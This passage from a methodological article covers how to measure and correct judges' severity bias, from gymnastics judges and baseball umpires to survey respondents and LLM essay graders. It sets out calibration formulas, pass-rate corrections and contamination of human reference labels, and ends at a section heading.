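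Experts' scores can also deserve more trust because of their working conditions. Adler and colleagues report that managers may inflate ratings to motivate staff, keep good relations with them or make their own team look successful. Experts who watch a recording of strangers have none of these motives. In gymnastics, slow-motion video can reveal faults that every live judge missed. Held-out experts can therefore detect a bias the judges share if haste, a poor view or a personal interest caused it and did not affect the experts, but not if it comes from training the experts share with the judges.

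A stronger reply is that in some settings experts set the standard rather than estimate it. A scoring guide cannot anticipate every answer, and somebody must decide whether an unexpected one earns the mark. If an exam board gives the principal examiner that authority, their considered decisions are correct by definition. The audit then measures how faithfully other examiners apply the board's standard, which the board needs to know to treat candidates alike.

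If the principal examiner's decisions are correct by definition, comparisons with them cannot show whether the standard is harsher than last year's or another board's. The definition also does not cover slips, such as overlooking a sentence at the end of an answer. Such a definition is less convincing in gymnastics because the rules state the deductions, so an expert who deducts the wrong amount for a clearly visible fault has made a mistake.

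*Where Student Teachers Struggle* (2026) measured how closely student teachers' scores for three essays matched a consensus of three experienced writing teachers. It makes a more modest claim for the experts' scores, describing them as a professional benchmark rather than absolute true scores. That description suits most of the comparisons above, which can support the claim that a judge is harsher than the chosen experts but would need further evidence to support the claim that the judge is too harsh.

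### A checklist for independence

An auditor who wants to claim more than a difference from particular experts can ask four questions about them.

- Who selected them? Experts who chose the judges may have chosen people who share their views, and judges who appointed the experts may have done the same. The organisation should also select benchmark items without regard to how well the experts or judges agree on them.
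- Who trained them? If the experts trained the judges, or the same person trained both, a shared mistake will not appear in the differences. Experts from another examining body or country can provide a check, provided that they apply the same rules.
- Could they see earlier marks? They should score before the judges do, or from copies without names, marks or comments. The judges should not see the experts' scores either and, if possible, should not know which items are benchmarks.
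- Did they score separately before any discussion? Keeping the separate scores allows the auditor to measure how much the experts differ. A single agreed score hides this.

The answers vary considerably between the audits described above.

| Reference | Connection with the judges | Experts unable to see earlier marks? | Separate scores first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckes's listening expert | Selected, trained and monitored them | Not reported | Only one expert |
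| Raczynski's four experts | Chose and scored their training essays | Yes, they scored first | Yes |
| Seeded exam answers | Senior examiners correct and retrain them | Yes, marks set before live marking | Varies, with no formal record |
| Principal examiners in Ofqual's studies | Approved them beforehand and graded them afterwards | Yes, for the 100 main scripts | Only one expert |
| Gymnastics review committees | Some members may be their friends | Not guaranteed | Not always |

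Better procedures can mostly achieve blindness and separate scoring. The experts' connection with the judges is harder to remove, because the people who know the rules best have usually taught them to others. An exam board could ask senior examiners who had no part in its training to re-mark a sample of seeds without seeing the definitive marks. If they gave consistently lower marks, the board would know its standard was more lenient than theirs, but it would need other evidence, such as performances scripted to a known level of quality, to decide which standard was right.

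## Reference points that do not come from judges' opinions

To check whether the experts' standard is right, an auditor needs a fact that does not depend on anyone's scores, such as how an item was made, where a ball went, or that two versions of an essay are equally good. The kind of bias the auditor can identify depends on the fact used.

| Outside information | Bias it can identify | Main assumption |
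|---|---|---|
| Items built to a known quality | Absolute severity | The items have the intended quality, and judges treat them like real ones |
| Physical measurements and later outcomes | Absolute severity, if the measurement and the score share a scale | The measurement captures what the scoring rules ask for |
| Two versions of an item that deserve the same score | Differential severity | The change does not affect what the item deserves |
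| Short descriptions that every judge scores (anchoring vignettes) | Relative severity, and absolute severity if the descriptions' own scores are justified | Judges understand the descriptions alike and score them as they score real items |

### Items built to a known quality

Suppose a mathematics test gives one mark for each of ten steps. An auditor writes a correct solution and then plants errors in three steps, leaving the other seven correct, so the answer deserves 7. A judge who gives such answers 8 on average is one mark too lenient, even if the whole panel does the same.

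Planting errors in an essay can show how a judge treats those errors, but not the judge's overall bias, because nobody knows what score the original essay deserves. For example, if the rules deduct two marks for the planted errors and a judge deducts only one, the judge is too lenient towards those errors but could still be too harsh overall.

Borman (1979), in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness*, tried to create whole performances that matched scores set in advance. Eight scripts showed a manager talking with a problem employee, and eight showed a recruiter interviewing a candidate. Each script had target scores on a seven-point scale for six or seven aspects of the job, such as establishing rapport. The targets for each aspect averaged 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. To keep the combinations realistic, five experts first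 estimated how strongly the aspects correlate. Actors then performed the scripts in videos of five to nine minutes.

Fourteen experts studied the scripts and rated the videos. Some had written scripts or acted in them, but they did not rate their own performances or know the overall distribution of the targets. Borman correlated the experts' average ratings with the targets separately for each of the 13 aspects. The median correlation was 0.91, and all but one were above 0.65. The exception was 0.42, which could mean that the actors did not convey the intended performance or that the experts misjudged it.

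The high correlations show that the experts mostly ranked the performances in the intended order. A constant bias does not change a correlation, so the experts could still have been too harsh or too lenient overall. Comparing their average rating with the target average of 4.0 would have tested this.

Borman then used the experts' average ratings, rather than the targets, as the "true scores" for assessing 146 students. This choice was reasonable because an actor's performance can differ from the plan, but it replaced a reference based on construction with one based on held-out experts. Borman also measured the students' accuracy by correlation, because the study was about how well people rank others.

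The targets also depended partly on opinion, because somebody had to decide what a recruiter who deserves 6 for rapport says and does. A constructed reference is firmer when the rules assign fixed marks to faults that anyone can count.

Judges may also treat constructed items differently from real ones. A planted error may stand out more than a natural one, and judges who recognise a test may take more care. A five-minute video leaves out most of what a manager learns about an employee in a year. A judge's bias may therefore differ between constructed items and real work. Exam boards avoid this problem by using real candidates' answers as seeds, but the marks for those answers must come from examiners.

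### Ball tracking and motion capture

When a baseball batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire judges whether it passed through the strike zone (a "strike", which helps the pitcher) or missed it (a "ball", which helps the batter). In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) began letting batters, pitchers and catchers challenge these calls, with cameras deciding the result. The league's data page, Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, defines the zone as a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

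Because the cameras can measure every pitch, an auditor can count how often each umpire errs in favour of the pitcher and how often in favour of the batter. This can reveal a bias that all umpires share. The players' union, the MLBPA, notes that umpires have called an oval zone whose size changes with the count of balls and strikes. Comparing umpires only with one another could miss this differential severity.

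Challenges alone do not give an umpire's error rate, because players challenge the calls they think are wrong and a team that fails twice normally loses the right to challenge. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players won 5,686 of 10,557 challenges in the first season. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%, but this gap is not evidence that umpires favour batters, because catchers may be better at choosing which calls to challenge.

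The measured error rate also depends on how the league defines a strike. Before 2026, the rulebook described a three-dimensional region over the plate, whose height depended on the batter's stance. *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-rating website Umpire Scorecards, says that umpires' calls had "no ground truth" at that time. The site therefore used a flat zone at the front of the plate and counted only near-certain errors. Its analysts estimate that removing this tolerance adds about 1.5 errors per 100 pitches, and that adopting the new zone adds about another 0.5. An umpire whose calls did not change would therefore look about two percentage points less accurate. According to Sports Illustrated, MLB's internal grading had long allowed umpires a two-inch buffer around the zone.

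The cameras locate the ball without consulting umpires, but the league chose the new zone's boundary partly to match what people expected. During tests in 2023, an MLB executive told the Athol Daily News that a flat zone, especially at the middle of the plate, minimised the number of pitches that "feel wrong to people". Considering people's expectations does not make the boundary wrong, since the league has the authority to define a strike.

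Umpires changed their calls when the definition of the strike zone changed. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) estimates that, for a six-foot batter, the area in which umpires call a strike at least half the time shrank from about 454 square inches early in the 2025 season to about 439 a year later. Umpires became stricter towards pitchers relative to a fixed region, but they may only have followed the new standard. China Daily's *Seeing things differently* (2026) reports that the league's public pitch data also switched to the new zone in 2026, so researchers who compare umpires across years need to apply one definition throughout.

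Gymnastics also has a camera system. Electronic Specifier's *Fujitsu and International Gymnastics Federation launch AI-powered Judging Support System* describes its introduction on all ten apparatuses at the 2023 World Championships. Human judges still scored the routines, but according to Government Technology, they could use the system to review disputed or blocked scores. Disputed routines, like challenged pitches, are not a random sample of a judge's work.

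A camera can measure the angle of a gymnast's body, but the measurement gives a reference score only where the rules tie a deduction to that angle. It gives no reference score for artistry, which judges also mark in aerobic and acrobatic gymnastics.

Other new technology in the sport only displays judges' opinions. FrancsJeux's *A system tested for greater transparency in grades* (2026) reports that a rhythmic gymnastics World Cup event in March 2026 showed each judge's marks in real time. The display makes it easier to compare judges with one another but adds no independent measurement. If judges can see it, it may also encourage the conformity that researchers found with open feedback.

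### Later outcomes

Later events can sometimes show whether a judge was right. Suppose a reviewer estimates the chance that each of 100 scientific findings will replicate, meaning that repeating the study will give the same result. If the estimates average 80% and only 60 findings replicate, the reviewer was 20 percentage points too optimistic, even if every other reviewer gave the same estimates.

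This works because the estimates and the outcomes share a scale. If the reviewer had scored the papers for quality out of ten, a replication rate of 60% would not mean their average score should have been 6. The Visa study's comparison of language models' risk assessments with payment data had the same limitation.

An outcome may also measure something the judge was not supposed to score. Replication tests whether a finding holds up, but a journal may also ask reviewers to reward originality. A student's later results depend on teaching and health as well as on ability at admission. An outcome such as a manager's rating of later work is another judge's opinion.

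Selection can hide one direction of error. If a university admits only the applicants whom its interviewers score highly, some of those students may fail, which is evidence of leniency. The rejected applicants never enrol, so nobody learns how many would have succeeded or whether the interviewers were too severe towards them.

### Contrasts between equivalent versions

An auditor can measure differential severity without knowing what any item deserves. Suppose a judge scores an essay twice, under two different names. Both versions have the true value $v_i$, and the judge has a constant bias $b_j$. The second name changes the judge's score by $d_j$. The two scores are

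$s_{ij1} = v_i + b_j + e_{ij1}$

$s_{ij2} = v_i + b_j + d_j + e_{ij2}$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$s_{ij2} - s_{ij1} = d_j + (e_{ij2} - e_{ij1})$

The true value and the constant bias both cancel, and the random errors average out over many essays, leaving $d_j$. If every judge on a panel favours the same name, the contrast shows this for each of them, whereas comparing each judge with the panel's consensus would not.

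Because the constant bias cancels, a contrast gives no information about absolute severity. If a judge gives an essay 60 under one name and 65 under the other, the judge favours the second name by five points, but the essay could deserve 60, 65 or some other score.

The method assumes that the change does not affect the score the essay deserves. A name meets this condition if the scoring rules concern only the text. But a name can suggest age and social class as well as sex, so the contrast measures raters' reaction to everything the name suggests. The Visa study's comparison of named and anonymous texts is another such contrast.

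A human judge who marks both versions of an essay may recognise the second. To avoid this, the auditor can assign the two versions at random to different judges, whose constant biases then cancel on average, though not exactly. A language model that keeps no record of earlier requests can score both versions.

#### Order of performance

Drawing the performing order at random can make early and late performers equally good on average, even though no competitor can repeat exactly the same performance at two points in a contest. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites research on figure skating in which performing one position later raised a competitor's percentile by 2% on average. It suggests that judges score cautiously at first because they do not know how good the later performers will be.

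To attribute such a gap to the judges, one must also assume that the order does not affect how well the skaters perform. A random draw makes the contest fair before the draw takes place, but, as Wang and Pananjady point out, the skater drawn first still has to compete in that position.

#### Reversing the scale

Judges may also be influenced by the numbers on the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this in seven language models in their audit, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (November 2026). They asked each model to score the same answers with 5 meaning "excellent" and then with 1 meaning "excellent", leaving the criteria unchanged. To compare the results, they subtracted each reversed score from 6, so that a 1 became a 5.

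Suppose a model would give an answer the score $q$ if the numbers had no influence, where $q$ is the true value plus the model's constant bias. Suppose also that a preference for high numbers adds $h$ to whatever number it produces. The normal score is $q + h$. The reversed score is $(6 - q) + h$, which converts back to $q - h$. Subtracting this from the normal score leaves $2h$, so the true value and the constant bias cancel again.

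Kim and colleagues counted how often the two scores matched exactly, rather than estimating $h$. They compared this with how often a model matched its own score when it repeated the normal test, because the models' scores vary even when nothing changes. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the test and 80.8% of the time after reversal, a drop of about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the repeated test, the two models would have looked equally sensitive to reversal.

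The seven models each took five sets of tests, giving 35 combinations. Reversal reduced agreement more than repetition did in 34 of them, and the difference exceeded two percentage points in 30. On the summaries, six of the seven models were least affected when they judged factual consistency, which they could check against the source, and most affected when they judged coherence or relevance.

Like other agreement figures, these do not show the direction of disagreement. An auditor would need the average signed difference to learn which scale makes a model more lenient.

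Averaging the two scores, $q + h$ and $q - h$, leaves $q$, but Kim and colleagues warn that this works only if the two effects are equal and opposite. Even then, $q$ still contains the model's constant bias. In their tests, averaging a normal and a reversed score raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but this compared an average of two scores with a single score. For four models, they then compared the mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 cases.

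#### Judges and their compatriots

A contrast can also use different items if several judges score each of them. Suppose a gymnastics judge gives a compatriot 9.2 when the other judges average 9.0, and gives a foreign gymnast 8.6 when they average 8.5. The judge is 0.2 more generous than the others to the compatriot but only 0.1 more generous to the foreign gymnast, which suggests a national bias of 0.1.

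In general, let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the true values of the compatriot's and the foreigner's routines, $\bar{b}$ the average bias of the other judges, and $n_j$ the judge's national bias. Leaving out random errors, the difference between the two gaps is

$[(v_1 + b_j + n_j) - (v_1 + \bar{b})] - [(v_2 + b_j) - (v_2 + \bar{b})] = n_j$

Each true value cancels within its bracket, and the judges' constant biases cancel between the brackets. The panel's average can be too high or too low without affecting the result, as long as the error is the same for both gymnasts.

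Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, applied a regression based on this idea to the federation's competition data. They compared each mark with the panel's median, subtracted the judge's usual difference from that median, and estimated the difference that remained for gymnasts from the judge's own country. They expressed the result as a multiple of the typical judging error for a routine of that quality.

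| Discipline | Bonus for compatriots, all gymnasts | Bonus for compatriots, top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Trampoline | −0.05 | 0.02 |

Chance could explain the figures for acrobatic gymnastics, trampoline and the rhythmic finals, but it is unlikely to explain the others. In men's artistic gymnastics, the typical error on a routine worth 9.0 is 0.15 points, so a bonus of 0.68 times the typical error is about 0.10 points. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant tendency for judges to mark down a compatriot's closest rivals.

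The method assumes that the other judges score a gymnast from the judge's own country as they score everyone else. If the whole panel favours a famous gymnast, a judge from the same country may look neutral. If the others undervalue an unfamiliar style that this judge understands and scores correctly, the judge may look biased. These panel errors are unlikely to explain an average over hundreds of marks from many countries, but they could explain one judge's result. Heiniger and Mercier accept that a judge with few marks for gymnasts from their own country may only have disagreed with the panel, and recommend checking those routines on video.

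National bias had little effect on medals in all-around finals in artistic gymnastics. When Heiniger and Mercier removed the marks judges had given compatriots, the order changed in 42% of the finals, but the top three changed in only one. Removing any judge's marks would change the order in some close finals, so bias may not have caused all these changes.

Statistics of this kind cannot show whether a judge acted deliberately. RNZ's *Gymnastics judge gets four-year ban for score manipulation in Olympics qualifier* (2025) reports that the sport's ethics body found, after an investigation, that a Cypriot judge had deliberately manipulated scores to help a compatriot qualify for the Paris Olympics. It banned the judge, who denies wrongdoing.

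### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face a version of the severity problem when people rate their own lives, because one person's "a lot" may be another's "some". *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) addressed this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates on the same scale.

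Researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five people who lacked clean drinking water. At one extreme, Alison's neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and seems likely to win. At the other, Moses cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

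The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than the Mexicans did, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election. When King and colleagues recorded where each person's self-rating fell among that person's ratings of the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked higher. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

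The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and that they all understand each vignette in the same way, apart from random error.

Panels can also use vignettes. Suppose judges A and D from the running example score the real essay 1 and two short descriptions of essays.

| Judge | Vignette 1 | Vignette 2 | Essay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 85 | 70 |
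| D | 55 | 75 | 60 |

The essay's position between the two vignettes is

$\dfrac{\text{essay's score} - \text{score of vignette 1}}{\text{score of vignette 2} - \text{score of vignette 1}}$

For both judges this is 5/20, or a quarter of the way from the first vignette to the second, so the ten-point difference in severity disappears. The formula also corrects for judges who stretch the scale. A judge who gives the vignettes 50 and 90 and the essay 60 also places the essay a quarter of the way between them. Vignettes can also link judges who have scored none of the same real items, for example at separate examination centres.

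This position alone does not determine essay 1's mark, because both judges' scores are consistent with different values for the vignettes. If the vignettes deserve 55 and 75, essay 1 deserves 60 and judge D is right, as in World 1. If they deserve 65 and 85, essay 1 deserves 70 and judge A is right, as in World 2. In a simple version of their model, King and colleagues set the values of two vignettes to 0 and 1 because "their values are arbitrary". That is enough to compare Chinese and Mexican respondents, but it would not show whether an examiner is too harsh for a fixed pass mark.

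To measure absolute severity, an auditor must therefore justify the scores assigned to the vignettes. Those scores may follow directly from the scoring rules, for example if a description lists exactly the faults for which the rules deduct marks. If a panel of experts supplies the scores, the experts' bias affects every judge's result. The judges must also score a description as they would score the essay it describes. This is harder to ensure when a phrase such as "a clear argument with minor errors" leaves them to imagine the argument and the errors.

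## Auditing LLM graders against human scores

Most essays and chatbot answers have no planted errors or camera measurements that could establish a correct score, so auditors usually compare LLM graders with human graders. The comparison shows how far an LLM grader departs from those humans' standard. Whether it shows anything more depends on who the humans were and whether the LLM grader influenced them.

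### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit of LLM essay graders, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The audit covered the 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection released in 2012. The twelve graders came from four providers. One grader became unavailable before the English part began, leaving eleven. The whole audit took about 110,000 requests and cost about $460.

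On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that gave higher scores than the human markers on average, by 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest grader, averaging 189 points below them. The two models had similar correlations with the human scores, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Sonnet.

Two trained people had independently scored each English essay, so Sunkavalli could compare the differences among the eleven LLM graders with those between human raters. Across the four sets of essays, the two people differed in average severity by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the LLM graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range across eleven graders will usually exceed a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the LLM graders' was 8 to 15 times as large. All eleven were harsher than the trained raters on all four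 sets.

A grader's severity in one setting did not reliably predict its severity in another. Llama 3.3, the only lenient grader of the Brazilian essays, scored the English ones lower than the trained raters did, by 19% of the scale. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the order of the graders almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall mark on the Brazilian essays, instead of five sub-scores, shifted some graders' scores by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. An organisation therefore needs to measure severity with its own instructions and essays.

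### Replacing the human zero point

Measuring the graders against their own average instead of the practice websites' scores adds 88 points to each figure and leaves the differences between graders unchanged. The shift is 88 points because the twelve graders scored that far below the websites on average.

| Grader | Compared with the human scores | Compared with the graders' average |
|---|---|---|
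| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | +118 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | +25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | −13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −101 |

The 219-point spread stays the same, but Nova Pro changes from severe to lenient, and the number of lenient graders among the twelve rises from one to six.

### Predictions that failed

Sunkavalli expected correcting for severity to change which graders agreed best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each grader's severity on half the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the graders by weighted kappa before and after the correction. Sixteen pairs of graders swapped places, but the largest swap was only 0.029, and chance alone could produce swaps of up to 0.107. The test could not have detected effects much smaller than 0.107, so severity may still matter a little when choosing between graders.

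Another prediction was "silent drift", in which a new version of a model becomes harsher or milder while its agreement with people stays the same. All five version changes shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points. Claude Sonnet became 45 points milder from version 4 to 4.5 and then 133 points harsher in version 4.6. But agreement also changed in four of the five cases, so those shifts were not silent. A school that tracked only agreement would often notice a change but could not tell whether the new version was harsher or milder.

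The graders also failed a test of accuracy. On three of the four English sets, even the best of them came no closer to the human scores than the two trained raters came to each other.

When Sunkavalli compared LLM graders and people on the same English essays, no grader showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The planned comparison had suggested that the graders showed more halo than trained people, but it compared Brazilian sub-scores with English ones. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the graders' halo.

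### Severity that seems to depend on quality

On average, the graders scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. They appear to compress the scale, but part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which would arise even with perfect graders. Suppose an essay deserves 600 and a human marker gives it 700 by mistake. The essay is then grouped with the strong ones, and a grader that correctly gives it 600 looks 100 points too severe.

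Each English essay had two human scores, which allowed a check. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the graders' scores with the second rater's. An essay that the first rater overmarked still goes into too high a group, but the second rater is no more likely than usual to have overmarked it, so the false pattern should disappear.

Compression remained clear on two of the four sets, where all eleven graders showed it. It was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. Some graders' severity therefore does vary with quality, but the Brazilian figures of +62 and −216 probably exaggerate how much.

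### Calibration with human-scored essays

The simplest remedy is to have people score a sample of anchor essays, calculate the grader's average difference from the human scores, and subtract it from all the grader's later scores. Sunkavalli tested this after completing the pre-registered analysis, using essays that were not part of the calibration.

Before calibration, the graders' root-mean-square error was 191 points. Calibration reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178, because it overfitted the sample.

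Most of the error remained because an offset is only one part of it:

typical error² = average bias² + remaining error²

Nova Lite's typical error was 216 points, and its average bias was −148. Even the best constant adjustment would leave an error of $\sqrt{216^2 - 148^2}$, or about 157 points.

With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration on 100 anchors cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. Nova Lite still put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve graders should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

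"Wrongful" here means contrary to the websites' scores, and calibration passes any bias in those scores on to the graders. Human markers also account for some of the remaining error. On one English set, judged against the second trained rater's scores, the first rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays. Uncalibrated graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

#### Monitoring new versions

Measuring the shift in severity between two versions of an LLM grader doesn't require human scores. If both versions score the same essays, the average difference between their scores estimates the shift.

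With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's monitor detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The exception was the 19-point change between two versions of Claude Opus. The difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of at least 47 points across essays. With 20 essays, the average difference has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7, and the monitor detected the shift 99% of the time.

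The school must then recalibrate. Anchoring each version of Sonnet separately on 100 essays removed the false 133-point fall on average, and the remaining error was about 13 points or less in 95% of simulated cases.

### Correcting a pass rate

Many LLM graders only mark answers as right or wrong, and the figure of interest is the share that are right. A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the grader passes

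$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$

The first term covers right answers that it correctly passes, and the second covers wrong answers that it lets through. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$\theta = \dfrac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$

Suppose people label a sample of answers and find that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the grader passes 72% of a large set of answers, the corrected pass rate is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.42/0.6, or 70%.

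The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If only 30% of answers were right, the same grader would pass 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 48%. It overstates every true rate below 75% and understates every rate above it, so an auditor can't correct it by subtracting a single bias. If an auditor calibrated it on a sample in which half the answers were right, it would pass 60% of the sample, ten points too many. Subtracting ten points from 72% would then give 62% instead of the true 70%.

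#### How precise the correction is

The formula dates from work on medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM graders and add a margin of error that allows for both samples. Let $n$ be the number of answers graded, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of labelled answers that are right and wrong, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ the sensitivity and specificity. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

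$\dfrac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$

With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected 70% has a 95% interval of about 61% to 79%. In simulations with samples of this size, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

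The human labels might give a more precise estimate without the grader. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and found 70% right, the interval would run from about 64% to 76%, which is narrower than the interval with the grader. Lee and colleagues show that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, a grader can improve on human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the grader helps when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

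The correction still works if the share of right answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, but the grader's error rates must be the same in both. If a grader makes more mistakes on long answers, its error rates will differ when the test answers are longer than the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers.

### Weak graders and borrowed error rates

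The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls it $J$, after the statistician W. J. Youden, and shows that errors in the correction grow in proportion to $1/J$. A three-point error in the numerator becomes a five-point error when $J$ is 0.6 and a 30-point error when $J$ is 0.1.

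Developers who compare two models can save money by using one set of human labels to estimate the grader's error rates for both. This is safe only if the grader is equally good at judging both models' answers. Fiedler tested the shortcut on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's.

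| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared labels was worse than not correcting at all. It put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Separate labels removed this false precision but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model's own answers and gives the grader's scores less weight when the grader is weak. It identified the better model but greatly overstated its lead.

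The grader was better at judging mathematics, and its two values of $J$ did not differ significantly. But with shared labels, Gemma appeared to be 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level. A check of $J$ can therefore reveal a problem with a comparison, but passing it does not guarantee that the comparison is sound. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model with a margin of error, and making a weaker claim when the grader is poor.

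All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the human raters pass too many answers, the corrected rate will estimate the share those raters would have passed.

### How a grader can influence its own reference

An audit of an LLM grader loses some of its value if the grader's errors affect the human scores, because the measured gap is then smaller than the gap between the grader and people scoring without it. Greater agreement can be harmless, however, if it comes from people and the grader both following the rules the organisation has chosen. In that case, it is the agreement the organisation wanted.

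#### People who see the grader's verdict

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggested labels affects people's own labeling. They had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people reading each excerpt. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others saw none. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and changed which labels they chose. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the reference, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

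A model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a model on 43.9% of labels when they worked alone and on 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

Some of this increase may come from better labels, because a suggestion can remind people of a label they had overlooked. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students who saw good suggestions were more accurate and more consistent, and still rejected about 30% of them. But deferring to the model also raises agreement with it, so an auditor who has only the assisted labels cannot tell how much of the increase comes from better labels and how much from deference.

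The problem is subtler when people label first and reconsider later. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) studied how language models respond to impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. They labelled 138 responses without seeing the LLM grader's verdicts. They then re-examined every response where they disagreed with the grader, settled its label, and reported 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.91.

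The re-examination probably corrected some real mistakes, since anyone can check whether a package exists. But reconsidering only the disagreements can only raise agreement, and it misses any mistake that the grader and the people share. It can also hide a grader's leniency. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, a grader passes 14 that people failed and fails six that people passed. Its pass rate is eight points higher than theirs. If people change their scores to match the grader's on half of each group, the difference falls to four points, although the grader has not changed.

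An auditor can avoid this by reporting the initial blind labels as well as the final ones. Reviewers could also re-examine a random sample of the agreements without knowing which label came from the grader. Dasu and colleagues did label blind in a separate classification of 30 responses, and they agreed with the grader on 29.

#### A shared rubric

People and LLM graders usually work from the same scoring rubric. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score images, job-application messages and humorous acronyms that people had made with the help of language models. For each task, three people scored 54 of these products using GPT-5's rubric, without knowing GPT-5's scores or which model had helped.

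The scores did not agree closely even though the raters shared a rubric. Scores from pairs of people correlated at 0.30 on average, and GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.30 with the average of the three people's scores. A fourth person like those three should correlate with their average at about 0.41, so these figures don't support Morabito and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

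Giving human raters and the LLM grader the same rubric aligns their standards without hiding where the grader departs from them. If the rubric itself rewards the wrong things, both will reward them, and the audit will not reveal this flaw in the rubric. The rubric can hide the grader's own errors if developers keep revising it until the grader matches a set of human labels, then test the grader on those same labels. Tuning the rubric this way is reasonable if the final test uses fresh labels.

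#### Training on similar human ratings

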